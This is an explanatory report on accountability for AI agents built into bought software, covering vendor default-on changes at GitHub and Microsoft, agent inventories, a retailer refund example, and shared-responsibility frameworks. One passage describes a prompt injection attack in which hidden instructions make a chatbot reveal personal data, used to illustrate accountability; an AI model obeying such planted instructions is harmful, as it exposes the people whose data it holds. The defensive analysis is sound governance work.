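# Accountability for AI agents built into third-party software

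## How AI agents arrive in software a company already uses

An embedded agent is an AI agent built into software that an organisation bought for another purpose, such as an office suite, a customer-service system, an HR platform or a coding tool. The vendor is the company that sells and operates the software, and the customer is the organisation that subscribes to it. The agent often arrives in an ordinary update, long after the customer signed the contract and finished its security review. PitchBook's *Clash of the Titans* (2026), a note for investors, lists some of the larger examples: Agentforce from Salesforce, Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Dynamics 365, Now Assist from ServiceNow and Joule from SAP.

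Vendors use the word "agent" loosely. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes an AI agent as a system that works towards particular goals with some independence, takes in information about its surroundings, acts on them and uses tools when it needs them. A tool here is any function of other software that the AI model can call, such as a search of the order database or a payment. The practical test is whether the system can change something. A chatbot that drafts a reply for an employee to send only produces text, whereas an agent looks up the order, compares it with the returns policy, issues the refund and closes the ticket. The research firm Gartner (2025) calls the drafting kind an assistant, and uses "agentwashing" for the common practice of calling assistants agents. Customers therefore can't rely on a product's name and have to find out what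 the feature can do.

*Agent Supplier or Featureware* (2026), from the research firm IDC, distinguishes four kinds of AI agent that a company may run, according to who makes the agent and how the customer gets it. In-application agents, the embedded kind, ship as part of a product, ready to use. Buyers configure low-code agents themselves in a visual builder that the vendor provides. Standalone agents are third-party products that run alongside existing applications. The buyer's own teams develop custom-built agents.

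Unlike other agents, an embedded agent can start work without the company ever deciding to adopt it. A company that builds an agent has a project and people who know how it works, and a company that buys a standalone agent has to approve the purchase. An embedded agent arrives in software the company bought earlier for something else, so the normal buying process doesn't require anyone to review the agent before it starts work. Low-code agents fall in between. The customer knows the agent exists because it configured the agent, but the vendor still supplies the builder and much of the underlying system.

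A member of an earlier expert panel said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Responsible AI at Risk* that someone harmed by a tool does not care whether the company built it or bought it. The panellist added that companies' responsible-AI programmes still concentrated on tools they had developed themselves.

Embedded agents make up roughly a third of the agents that large organisations run. Salesforce's *Multi-Agent Adoption to Surge 67% by 2027* reports a survey of 1,050 IT leaders in October and November 2025, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. On average, they classed 34% of their existing agents as "embedded agents within enterprise platforms", 36% as "prebuilt SaaS agents" and 30% as custom-built. (SaaS, or software as a service, is software used online.) Salesforce sells embedded agents, so it has an interest in the result. The first two categories are also hard to separate,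 and some of the prebuilt agents may well count as embedded under the definition above. Plans for 2026 look similar. *Agentic AI Platforms* (Ward-Dutton and North Rizza, 2026) presents an IDC survey of 1,007 respondents, in which each of IDC's four kinds of agent made up about a quarter of those planned.

Several larger numbers in circulation are forecasts. In August 2025 Gartner predicted that 40% of enterprise applications ("up to 40%" further down the same press release) would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. IDC (2025) projected more than 1 billion active agents worldwide by 2029, forty times the 2025 number. Microsoft (2026) counted more than 50 million agents that organisations registered in its Agent 365 management console between May and November 2026, but that total covers agents of every kind.

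### An invented example

A hypothetical retailer pays $240,000 a year for an online customer-service platform. Its staff use the platform to answer shoppers and, until now, to approve refunds by hand. An update from the vendor adds an agent that can read a shopper's message, look up the order and issue a refund of up to $200 without anyone's approval. The agent handles 5,000 requests a month, and the average refund is $80.

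If every request ended in a refund, the agent would pay out 5,000 × $80 = $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year, which is twenty times the subscription price. If every refund hit the $200 ceiling, the total would be $1 million a month. Nobody at the retailer intended to delegate spending on that scale when they subscribed to a help desk. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the retailer loses nothing at first, but the shopper loses $80 and may struggle to reach a person to dispute the decision.

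### The chain from model developer to shopper

The model developer is the company whose AI model the agent runs on. Sometimes this is the vendor, but in the example it is a separate firm that the vendor pays to use its model. The retailer's administrators control whatever settings the vendor offers, and its service staff work alongside the agent. The shopper is the affected person, someone who experiences the effects of the agent's action and may have no contract with the vendor. The table gives each party's usual position, though contracts and products vary.

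| Party | In the example | Usually sees | Usually can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The firm that trained the model | How it trained and tested the model; little about refunds or their consequences | The model itself, and when to retire an old version |
| Vendor | The firm that runs the customer-service platform | Its own instructions to the model, the agent's tools, activity on the platform | The choice of model, the tools, the instructions, the settings on offer |
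| Customer | The retailer, through its administrators | Its own settings, the records the vendor shows it, refunds in its accounts | The settings on offer, its refund policy, whether to renew |
| Employee | A member of the service staff | The conversation and its outcome | A single case, if the product allows an override |
| Affected person | The shopper | The reply, and whether the money arrives | Very little, beyond complaining |

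Real chains are often longer. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) also counts infrastructure providers, data providers and intermediaries among the parties, and finds large differences in what each party knows. The model developer is often a subprocessor, meaning a company that handles the customer's data on the vendor's behalf.

One reason the parties see so little of each other's work is the system prompt, a block of standing instructions that a company places before the user's input. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in the chain can add its own prompt while seeing only the text it added. If the refund agent began refusing shoppers with foreign surnames more often than others, the retailer could not tell whether the cause was its own instructions, the vendor's, or the combination of the two. The paper links this to the "accountability horizon",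 the limit of what a party can see along its own supply chain.

More openness between the companies would only partly help. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as the most likely reason that suppliers don't share what they know about risks, but adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk. Some risks also come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only once the customer uses the system, so no supplier could have disclosed them in advance.

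According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), hiring platforms can deny employers the applicant data they need for legally required audits, and then nobody can establish whether discrimination began in the platform's filter or in the employer's own tool. Each company can claim to have complied even when the combined system discriminates. Applicants know least, because even those who learn that AI screened them do not find out which factors it extracted or what threshold they missed.

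When a customer uses several vendors, each platform may keep a separate record of its agents, so IT staff have to check every platform to learn what is running. Microsoft makes this point in promoting its own console.

### Why online software changes under the customer

When a company installs software, it holds its own copy, so its IT department can decide when to upgrade, try the new version on a few machines, and stay on the old one for years. Online software runs on the vendor's servers, and all customers use the same service through a browser or an app. When the vendor changes the service, it changes for everyone, and customers often cannot keep the old version because the vendor no longer runs it.

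The change may still arrive in stages. Microsoft (2026) says in its release notes for Microsoft 365 Copilot that it introduces features to some users in each customer's organisation before expanding to the rest. Staging limits the damage from a faulty release, but it does not let the customer keep the old version.

The same notes show the pace of updates. In the week covered by the 4 November 2026 entry, Copilot gained a SharePoint list agent, which sets up structured lists from a written request. The entry also includes changes to Excel and new reports for administrators. The full page of notes is more than 120,000 words long.

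A customer controls these changes mostly through the settings that the vendor chooses to provide. Some new features are active unless an administrator turns them off, while others have to be enabled first. Some changes, such as a switch to a newer model, may have no setting at all.

### Four kinds of update

The updates that matter for agents are a new agent, a new model behind an existing agent, new tools or permissions, and a new subprocessor. A single release can combine them. They differ in how easily a customer notices them and in what the customer would have to recheck.

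A new agent is the easiest to notice, because the vendor usually wants customers to use it and gives it a name and a button. It also brings the biggest change. Before the update, the retailer's staff decided every refund, but afterwards software decides many of them under rules the retailer may not have read.

The model behind an existing agent can change while the screen, the agent's name, its tools and the $200 ceiling stay the same. The new model may treat borderline requests differently, for example by accepting a blurred photograph of a broken vase that the old one would have questioned. The retailer can learn little about such cases from any tests it ran on the old model. The vendor can cause similar changes by rewriting the agent's system prompt. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all of the 30 agents it examined rely on three families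 of models, so one developer's new release can affect many products at about the same time.

New tools or permissions let an agent do more, even if its model and instructions stay the same. Agent permissions cover what an agent may read, change, send, spend or delegate, and which of these steps need a person's approval. If the vendor raised the refund ceiling from $200 to $500, refunds in the example's worst month would rise from $1 million to $2.5 million. A tool for changing delivery addresses would add no refund spending, but a fraudster could then ask the agent to redirect an order.

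A new subprocessor may not change the agent's behaviour. The vendor might move the model to another hosting company or hire a firm to transcribe phone calls, and a new company would then handle shoppers' names and complaints. The customer has to check again where its data goes and which promises cover it. For hiring tools, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* recommends that vendors disclose any sharing of applicants' data with third-party services when they sign the contract, and update the disclosure as their practices change. Switching to a different developer's model can also add a new subprocessor in the same release.

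### Who audits, who constrains, who answers

It is hard to say who is accountable in a chain like this because many people contribute to the outcome. Scholars call this the problem of many hands. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that the problem has grown as developers reuse whole models the way they once reused code. The paper separates the questions of who is accountable, to whom, and under which circumstances. For embedded agents, it also helps to split the question of who is accountable by the work that somebody has to do.

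An auditor has to establish that the agent exists, what it can do and what it has done. The retailer has the strongest motive to audit because its money is at stake, but the vendor holds the agent's instructions and most of the records.

The vendor built the $200 ceiling that constrains the agent. The retailer can lower it only if the vendor offers a setting for that, and neither company can retrain the model.

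Somebody has to explain a bad outcome, correct it and pay for any loss. The shopper will turn to the retailer, because the retailer's name is on the website and the shopper has probably never heard of the vendor.

The retailer is therefore the first to be held accountable for an agent that it can only partly audit and constrain. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) would treat such a system as a stack of layers and assign liability to whoever controls the layer that failed. Recording a downstream company as the system's owner would not, by itself, make that company responsible for layers beyond its control. This is fair to a retailer that had no say in the model, but it gives no clear answer when no single layer failed. Suppose the vendor's prompt tells the agent to settle complaints quickly, the retailer's policy allows refunds for late delivery, and the model classes any complaint about waiting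 as a late delivery. Each part is defensible alone, but together they lead the agent to refund customers whose deliveries were not late. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that companies in modular chains tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control, and may ignore harm elsewhere.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes a wider test, which allocates responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. The test does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that uses the AI. Under it, the retailer would bear part of the loss because it could have looked at the first month's refunds. The vendor would also bear part because it wrote one set of instructions and was best placed to see how they worked with the other set.

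## Noticing a new agent and deciding whether to allow it

Vendors ship some agents on by default, so they run unless an administrator turns them off. A customer that wants to decide whether to allow an agent needs someone to read the vendor's notices, find the setting that controls the agent, record the agent and its owner in an inventory, get a decision, and set the choice by hand. Setting it by hand matters even when the agent is already off, because a vendor can change how it treats a setting that nobody has touched, as GitHub and Microsoft both did in 2026.

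### How GitHub changed its defaults

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, sells an AI coding assistant called GitHub Copilot, which is separate from Microsoft 365 Copilot. It includes agents that write and change code. A large customer has an "enterprise" account, which can contain several "organisations", for example one per division. Administrators at both levels control features through settings that GitHub calls policies. A policy that nobody has set is "unconfigured".

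In November 2025, GitHub fixed an error that had sometimes let an organisation turn on a feature when the enterprise had left the policy unconfigured. GitHub confirmed that the organisation's policy would default to disabled in such cases, so an administrator could keep new features out by leaving the settings unconfigured.

GitHub reversed this for AI models the following summer. On 29 July, it announced in *Default model enablement for Copilot Business and Enterprise* (2026) that unconfigured models would follow a new overall default from 26 August, set to "enabled" unless an administrator changed it. Enforcement reached customers at different times between 26 August and 1 September, under the schedule in GitHub's *Global model policy generally available*. GitHub left explicit choices unchanged.

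Models still in preview, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and models outside GitHub's data-retention agreement stay off whatever the default, according to GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models*. The data-retention exclusion still applied in November, when GitHub (2026) released Claude Fable 5.2 to business customers with its policy off because the model requires data retention.

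GitHub then announced a similar default for features in its changelog on 24 September, to take effect on 22 October, according to Digital Matters' *GitHub Copilot Default Enablement* (2026). It covers finished features that nobody has configured and two named policies, one for automated code review and one for MCP servers, which connect Copilot to tools and data outside the code. Convective's *GitHub Copilot Defaults Flip Oct 22* quotes the warning in GitHub's documentation: "if you don't take action, unconfigured features will be enabled on October 22."

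Both of those accounts predate 22 October, so they report a plan. An undated GitHub documentation page says the feature default will become active "soon", which doesn't show whether GitHub kept to the date. Administrators would need to check the settings themselves.

Agent mode lets Copilot carry out tasks of several steps inside a programmer's editor. GitHub enabled it for every user before giving administrators a policy for turning it off. When GitHub added the policy, it set it to "enabled" to avoid disruption.

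### How Microsoft changed its defaults

When Microsoft first offered Anthropic's Claude models in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in September 2025, customers had to opt in. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* quotes Microsoft's statement that its customer agreements, data-residency commitments and audit requirements did not apply to the Anthropic service.

Microsoft then made Anthropic a subprocessor, which brought Anthropic's models under Microsoft's own data-protection terms. Microsoft gave administrators a new setting for the models on 8 December 2025 and turned the models on for most commercial customers on 7 January 2026. Microsoft says the setting also applies to agents, including the Researcher agent and those in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The models stayed off by default for customers in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA),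 and were not available in government clouds.

The European exception soon narrowed. Microsoft added a separate setting for Claude in its Office apps and turned it on by default for European and UK customers whose accounts were created after 25 March 2026. Their data was still processed outside the EU Data Boundary, the area within which Microsoft promises to keep European customers' data. On 5 November, Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that Microsoft would move the processing inside the boundary.

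The main default is also due to change. Microsoft will enable the models on 9 December 2026 unless an administrator has disabled them, according to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026). The same date appears in erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026) and, for the UK, in Constantin's *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (2026).

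The exception probably existed because Anthropic processed the data in the United States, as Office 365 for IT Pros suggested at the time. That reason stops applying once Microsoft moves the processing. But the default no longer protects a German company that left the setting off for another reason, such as not having tested Claude yet.

Microsoft gave much less time for models that OpenAI runs on its own servers. A setting for these models appeared in the admin console on 9 July 2026 and was initially switched off. Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026) stated that the setting would turn on automatically 15 days later, on 24 July, unless an administrator chose "No users". Anyone who checked on 10 July would have found it off and could easily have concluded that they didn't need to act.

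### Reading the notices

Each vendor announces changes through its own channel. Microsoft posts notices in the Message Center, a feed inside its admin console, and marks some with a date to act by. For Copilot, GitHub's *Learning about new features and models* recommends the changelog and the list of features. The retailer's help-desk vendor might use release notes, an email to whoever signed the contract, or a banner in the product. Somebody at the retailer should monitor all of these channels, and a deputy should cover holidays, since the 30 days before Microsoft enabled the Anthropic models included Christmas and New Year.

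A dated copy of any notice that sets a deadline is worth saving, because the Message Center shows only the current version. Microsoft revised its OpenAI notice on 14 July, five days into the 15-day period, and an independent archive preserved the original.

GitHub's classification of its features is a useful first filter. "Assistive" features need a person to review their suggestions before anything changes, while "agentic" features research, plan and make changes on their own. The release stage also matters, because customers have to opt in to a public preview, but the agent may be turned on by default at general release months later. A customer who dismissed the preview should still note the agent and watch for its general release date.

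Vendors can also announce important changes under dull headings. On 28 August 2026 GitHub (2026) published a notice about "policies and billing" that opened with new payment rules for credit-card customers. Further down, it announced that chat on the website, chat in the mobile app and the cloud agent would become one product with one policy, on by default, no earlier than 28 September. GitHub would also keep chat data for the life of the account instead of 28 days. A customer that opted out would lose Copilot on the website and in the mobile app. Someone scanning only for new agents could have missed these changes, because the cloud agent was not new.

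### Finding the setting

One product may have several settings for what looks like one choice. In the Microsoft 365 admin center, the main control for outside models is under Copilot, then Settings, then "AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors". European and UK customers have an additional setting for Claude in the Office apps, and changing it doesn't affect the main one. Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has further controls in another console.

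GitHub governs the Copilot desktop app and the command-line version separately, so blocking one leaves the other available. If an employee has access through two organisations in the same enterprise and only one of them has disabled a feature, the employee can usually still use it. An administrator may not expect these results, and should therefore log in as an ordinary user, or ask one to check, after changing a setting.

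Customers can't turn off some components. For example, GitHub runs certain background features on what it calls utility models, which customers cannot disable, and it advises customers to monitor these models for compliance. If the retailer can't find a control for its refund agent, it should ask the vendor in writing whether one exists and who can change it, and record the answer in the inventory even if there is no control.

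### Keeping an inventory

An inventory is a list of the agents a company runs, with enough detail for someone else to pick up the work. A spreadsheet is adequate for a company with a few dozen products. The retailer's entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Product | Customer-service platform, $240,000 a year |
| What the agent can do | Read messages, look up orders, issue refunds of up to $200 without approval |
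| Scale | 5,000 requests a month; average refund $80 |
| Model developer | A separate firm, which the vendor should name |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Setting | Where it is, its present value, who last changed it and when |
| Decision | Who made it, on what date and for what reason |
| Next check | A fixed date, or the vendor's next notice about the agent if that comes first |

The owner should be someone who is responsible for the agent's work, in this case refunds. An IT administrator can turn the agent on or off but has no particular reason to notice that refunds for late delivery have doubled.

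Agent registries build part of this list automatically. An administrator connects another vendor's platform to Microsoft's Agent 365 console once, and the console then copies in that platform's agents. Each entry shows what the agent is, where it came from, who owns it and which tools it uses. For some platforms, Microsoft adds a record of what people asked the agent to do, what it did and whether it succeeded.

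Microsoft is also giving connected agents their own identities in Entra, its system for managing logins, so that administrators can tell agents from employees and revoke an agent's access. It expects to finish extending this to Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow, Oracle and several other platforms in December 2026. GitHub can now also send its agents' activity to the console, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Plugin-Only Setting and Agent 365 Audit Streaming*.

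A registry misses agents on platforms that the customer has not connected or that the registry does not support. Large vendors are well covered, but a retailer using a smaller help-desk product may find no connector for it. For some connected platforms, the console may show that an agent exists but little about what it has done. Registries also commonly miss agents on employees' own computers, and Microsoft announced tools in November for finding them.

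Embedded agents are also harder to track in a registry. Nobody at the retailer created the refund agent, so the owner field may be empty or name an administrator who never chose the agent. The vendor may also treat the agent as a feature of its product, with no separate entry for a registry to copy. And a registry lists only agents that already exist, so the retailer can't use it to learn of one that the vendor will switch on next month.

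Two simple checks find many of the agents that a registry misses. The retailer can go through the accounts department's list of every software subscription it pays for and check which products now include agents. It can also search its refund records for payments that no employee approved. This second check finds an agent only after money has gone out, but it works even if the vendor hasn't told anyone about the agent.

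### Deciding before the deadline

The customer can usually limit a new agent's use instead of fully accepting or refusing it. Microsoft lets administrators enable outside models for everyone, for chosen users and groups, or for no one. GitHub recommends trying a new feature with some users first. The retailer might let the agent handle one product category for a month while staff review its refunds.

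Often the difficulty is that the review committee doesn't meet before the notice period ends. If a committee meets every 30 days and a notice is equally likely to arrive on any day between meetings, the chance that a meeting falls before the deadline is the notice period in days divided by 30, for notice periods of up to 30 days.

| Change | Notice given | Takes effect | Days | Chance of a meeting in time |
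|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Anthropic models | 8 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 30 | 100% |
| Microsoft: OpenAI-operated models | 9 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 15 | 50% |
| GitHub: models | 29 July 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 28 | 93% |
| GitHub: features | 24 September 2026 | 22 October 2026 | 28 | 93% |

These figures are generous because they assume someone reads the notice the day it appears and the committee can take it up at once. If the committee closes its agenda a week before each meeting, the chance falls to 70% (21 in 30) for a 28-day notice and about 27% (8 in 30) for a 15-day notice.

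If the help-desk vendor gave the retailer 15 days' notice and the committee missed the deadline, the agent could run for up to 15 days before anyone reviewed it. It would handle 2,500 requests in that time and could pay out as much as $200,000 at the average refund. On average, the delay and the exposure would be half that. The exposure is the amount the retailer would have delegated without deciding to. The actual loss would be smaller, because staff would have approved many of those refunds anyway. With 28 days' notice, the agent could run unreviewed for at most two days, and the exposure would be about $27,000.

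More frequent meetings would help, but it is simpler to let one named person turn an agent off as soon as the notice arrives. The committee can then decide at its usual pace whether to turn it on. The retailer waits a few weeks for a feature it previously managed without. The vendor sets the notice period unless the contract guarantees one, but this rule works even with a short period, as long as somebody reads the notices.

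### Making the choice explicit

Once the customer has decided, an administrator should select "enabled" or "disabled" for that agent, even if the screen already shows the desired result. GitHub preserved explicit choices through both of its 2026 changes. In its model settings, "Delegate to default policy" means that the model's setting follows the overall default, including any later changes to it.

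A setting called "Default" can change in the same way. GitHub's automated code review has several levels of effort, and on 28 September 2026 "Default" changed from Lite to Balanced. Customers who had left the setting on "Default" moved to Balanced, while those who had selected Lite by name kept it.

GitHub's feature policy has three options: enabled, disabled, and "Let organizations decide". Convective warns that if an enterprise picks the third, settings that an organisation has not configured still follow the default. So the enterprise administrator has to tell each organisation's owner that they need to decide, and by when.

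Even an explicit choice lasts only as long as the setting it belongs to. When Microsoft replaced its first Anthropic setting, European customers who had opted in had to opt in again. Outside Europe the new setting was on by default, so a company that had declined the original would have had to decline again. The inventory should therefore record the setting's name along with the decision, so that someone knows to review the decision when the vendor announces that it is retiring the setting.

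Colleagues can also undo an administrator's choice. GitHub warns that policies drift when too many people can change them, and advises customers to review who has that access and watch the audit log for changes. An administrator should also recheck the setting the day after any announced switch.

### The case for defaults

Vendors argue that enabling features by default saves administrators work and gets improvements to users sooner. GitHub's documentation describes default enablement as a way to give users the latest features and models without waiting for an administrator. For software in general, there is also a strong security argument for updating by default, since attackers exploit known flaws in systems that nobody has updated.

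The default does save customers work, at least for models. GitHub retired four Copilot models on 2 October, after 29 days' notice, and six more on 19 October (GitHub, 2026). Another ten are due to be retired between 16 November and 18 December, according to KBY Technologies' *GitHub Copilot Model Retirements*, which makes 20 models in eleven weeks. Customers that accept the default get eligible replacements automatically. Those that refused it have to enable replacements themselves, or their programmers may lose a familiar model and be unable to use its suggested successor.

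GitHub sets the pace that creates this work, but it also helps customers avoid some of it by supporting certain models for a year, so that they can build on something stable. A company that mainly wants less administration could standardise on one of those models and refuse the default.

Microsoft justified the OpenAI setting as a quicker route to new models, beginning with GPT-5.6. But it also planned to offer GPT-5.6 through its own Azure service, which the setting doesn't affect. Speed is therefore a weaker reason for the setting, because a customer that chose "No users" could still expect to get the model, though it risked some delay and the loss of some features.

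The security argument applies to fixes for software the customer already runs. GitHub and Microsoft did not present any of these default changes as a security fix. A newer model may well be harder to manipulate than the one it replaces, and a vendor that could show this would have a good reason to release it quickly. But a new connector or the power to issue refunds gives an attacker something more to exploit. Vendors could patch existing functions automatically and still ask customers before adding new ones.

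Both companies accept that some changes need the customer's agreement, but these exceptions mostly concern where data goes and who keeps it. GitHub withholds models that retain data, but it included MCP servers, which extend what Copilot can reach, among the features it turns on by default. For an agent that spends money or changes records, what it can do matters at least as much as where its data goes. The retailer could reasonably accept new versions of a drafting tool by default but require explicit approval for anything that can issue a refund.

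When GitHub began enforcing the model default, it said it was considering whether to require administrators to choose the overall setting themselves, so that each policy would reflect an intentional choice "rather than an inferred one".

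## Dividing duties between vendor and customer

A customer that has allowed an agent still has to agree with the vendor on which parts of it each will look after. When companies faced the same problem in moving their systems onto other firms' servers, the cloud industry developed the shared-responsibility model, a table that divides security and compliance duties between the cloud provider and the customer. In 2026 two industry groups extended the idea to AI agents.

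### How duties move in the cloud

A cloud provider secures the buildings, the hardware and the software that lets many customers share a machine. The customer secures what it puts there, such as data, user accounts and applications. The industry calls the provider's part security "of" the cloud and the customer's part security "in" the cloud, as Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* explains. The division depends on what the customer rents.

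| Duty | Rented servers (infrastructure as a service, IaaS) | Rented platform for the customer's own code (PaaS) | Finished application (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Application code | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Settings and user accounts | Customer | Customer | Customer, within what the provider offers |
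| Data the customer puts in | Customer | Customer | Customer |

Because the retailer rents a finished application, it has fewer duties and much less control than if it had built its own help desk on rented servers. In that case, its programmers would have had to patch the operating system and write the refund code, but no refund agent could have appeared without their work.

### What Capital One settled

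In July 2019 Capital One, an American bank, announced that a hacker had stolen personal data on about 98 million Americans who had applied for its credit cards. The bank kept the data on servers it rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

The attack exploited both a mistake by the bank and a feature of the cloud. According to Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), the bank had misconfigured a web application firewall, which filters traffic between the internet and a website. The hacker used a technique called server-side request forgery to make the firewall relay requests to AWS's metadata service, which gives each rented server temporary credentials for the other resources it may use.

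In a letter quoted in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services*, AWS's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, argued that under the shared-responsibility model, Capital One was responsible for the firewall and the permissions behind it. He blamed the misconfigured firewall and permissions that were probably broader than the bank intended. Banking Dive reports that he also said only customers know what they meant to do with the resources they control. The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also held the bank responsible for its share of the duties. The OCC (2020) fined Capital One $80 million for failing to set up effective risk assessment before it moved to the cloud, and for being slow to correct the failure.

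Two senators and AWS disagreed about whether AWS should have made its metadata service harder to trick. Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate and wrote that Amazon "shares some responsibility" for the theft, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Wyden's office. They pointed out that Google had included protection against this kind of attack since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017. AWS called the letter baseless and said the hacker could have used several other methods once past the firewall.

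The courts never decided the point. People whose data the hacker had taken sued both companies, and in September 2020 a federal judge let negligence and other claims go ahead against both, at least in part, as Mealey's (2020) reported. Amazon asked for judgment without a trial, but the parties settled while that request was pending, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). Capital One would pay $190 million, and the claimants would release both AWS and the bank, according to a summary by the law firm Moore & Van Allen. Both companies denied all liability, as American Banker's *Capital One settles class action cyber lawsuit for $190 million* reported.

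AWS announced a second version of the service in November 2019, in *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities*. The new version requires a program to request a token and present it with each later request, which blocks many relayed requests. But customers had to make the switch themselves, and Datadog Security Labs found that they were slow to do it. AWS did not announce until 2023 that new server types would use the safer version unless the customer enabled the old one (InfoQ, 2023).

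The table specified who had to configure the firewall, but not how well the provider had to protect a customer who configured it badly. The division of duties for the refund agent has the same gap. The retailer may be responsible for the agent's settings, but the vendor decides which settings exist, what their defaults are and how much money a wrong one can lose.

### Five layers and one accountable party

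The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) adapts the cloud table to AI. The coalition is an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, and its board approved the framework on 26 May. Earlier AI versions of the table had three layers. The coalition uses five, and for a finished AI application it divides them like this:

| Layer | Customer's part | Provider's part |
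|---|---|---|
| AI Business and Usage | Governance policies, user training, rules for acceptable use | Usage analytics, administrator controls, compliance reports |
| AI Information | Data governance and classification, privacy policies | Content filtering, encryption, data location |
| AI Application | Configuration, business rules, workflow design | Application design, safety systems, plugins |
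| AI Platform | Choice of model if the provider offers one, usage limits | Running the model, guardrails, computing infrastructure |
| AI Model Provider | None | The model, its safety, its training data |

The coalition lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, GitHub Copilot and ServiceNow's AI agents as finished applications, so most embedded agents belong in that category of its table. Security Boulevard's table instead puts copilots in the platform category, where customers must also vet extensions and manage integrations. A customer and its vendor should therefore agree on which table to use before discussing individual duties.

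The framework's central rule is that each component should have exactly one accountable party. The coalition follows the usual management vocabulary, in which the accountable party answers for a result and the responsible party does the work. It illustrates the rule with a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a customer-facing chatbot reads, causing it to reveal personal data. The model provider is accountable for how susceptible the model is to such instructions and for documenting that weakness. The platform provider is accountable for isolating customers' systems from one another, the application developer for the checks that should have kept the chatbot away from the data, and the deploying organisation for classifying the data and deciding what the chatbot could reach.

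This is a practical way to run an incident, because four teams can start on four repairs without first agreeing who was at fault.

The summary table in the Coalition for Secure AI framework is less clear. For finished applications, it marks the customer's part as "Shared" in four of the five layers and "N/A" in the fifth. A retailer that read only this column would learn that it had some duty in four layers, but not what the duty was. This could still fit the one-party rule, since each layer contains many components and each component could have its own accountable party. The fuller division above follows this approach by separating application design from configuration.

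The summary table contradicts itself in seven places. It marks the provider's part as "Provider-managed" in every layer of every kind of service, which the legend defines as the provider owning and operating the layer. In those seven places, it also marks the customer's part of the same layer as "Customer-owned", which the legend defines as the customer having full accountability and the provider offering no default controls. A separate table of application components makes the developer accountable for safety systems and the customer responsible for them. For a finished application, the retailer would then have to work on safety code it can't see. This conflicts with the division above, which gives safety systems to the provider.

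### Autonomy and accountability

The coalition also shifts accountability according to how independently an agent works, using six levels adapted from a scale for self-driving vehicles. The "agent provider" in the table supplies the platform on which developers build and run agents. The application developer of an embedded agent is normally the vendor.

| Level | What people do | What the agent may do | Coalition's example | Mainly accountable for the agent's behaviour |
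|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Everything | Give information | Search | User or customer |
| L1 | Start each action | Take single steps | Code completion | User or customer |
| L2 | Approve its plans | Act after approval | Document drafting | Application developer |
| L3 | Watch it work | Act within guardrails | Automated testing | Application developer |
| L4 | Handle exceptions | Act alone in one domain | Scheduled reports | Developer and agent provider |
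| L5 | Review afterwards | Decide across domains | Research agents | Developer and agent provider |

At the upper levels, the customer stays accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when a person must step in. In announcing the framework, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) describes an agent that negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm. In this example, the platform provider handles the engine that coordinates the agent's steps, the developer handles the guardrails on what the agent can agree to, and the firm answers for the business rules.

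There is good reason for accountability to move toward whoever designed the agent's limits. An employee who starts every step can stop a bad one, but when the employee only reads a report the next morning, prevention depends on those limits.

The boundaries between levels are less convincing. The coalition keeps accountability with the user at L0 and L1 because a person starts or approves every operation. But approval also defines L2, where accountability passes to the developer. If a retailer's employee approves a $150 refund that the agent proposed, the retailer would be accountable under the coalition's reasoning for L0 and L1, but the vendor would be accountable because the operation fits L2.

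At L4 and L5, the developer and the agent provider share accountability for the agent's behaviour. This conflicts with the one-party rule, because the framework doesn't divide behaviour into components and make one party accountable for each. The conflict disappears if the help-desk vendor also built the platform its agent runs on. If the vendor licensed the platform from another firm, the retailer could face two companies that are each only partly accountable for what the agent does.

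The refund agent's level depends on how closely the retailer's employees supervise it. If they watch its conversations as they happen, it is at L3, and if they take only the cases it passes on, it is at L4. Watching 5,000 requests a month for two minutes each would take about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job, so many retailers would drift to L4 without any change in the software. The vendor might then argue that it had designed the agent for closer supervision, so the retailer should record the level it is using, and the vendor should state the level it designed for.

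The coalition recommends that customers review the classification of agents at L3 or above every quarter. If an update raised the agent's autonomy the day after a review, the agent could handle 15,000 requests, worth $1.2 million at the average refund, before the next review. Reviewing the classification after each notice from the vendor would be safer.

The levels also don't reflect what is at stake. A scheduled report and an unsupervised refund can both be L4, though only the refund spends money. The retailer can tell from the level how much supervision the agent gets, but needs the refund limit and monthly volume to judge the possible loss.

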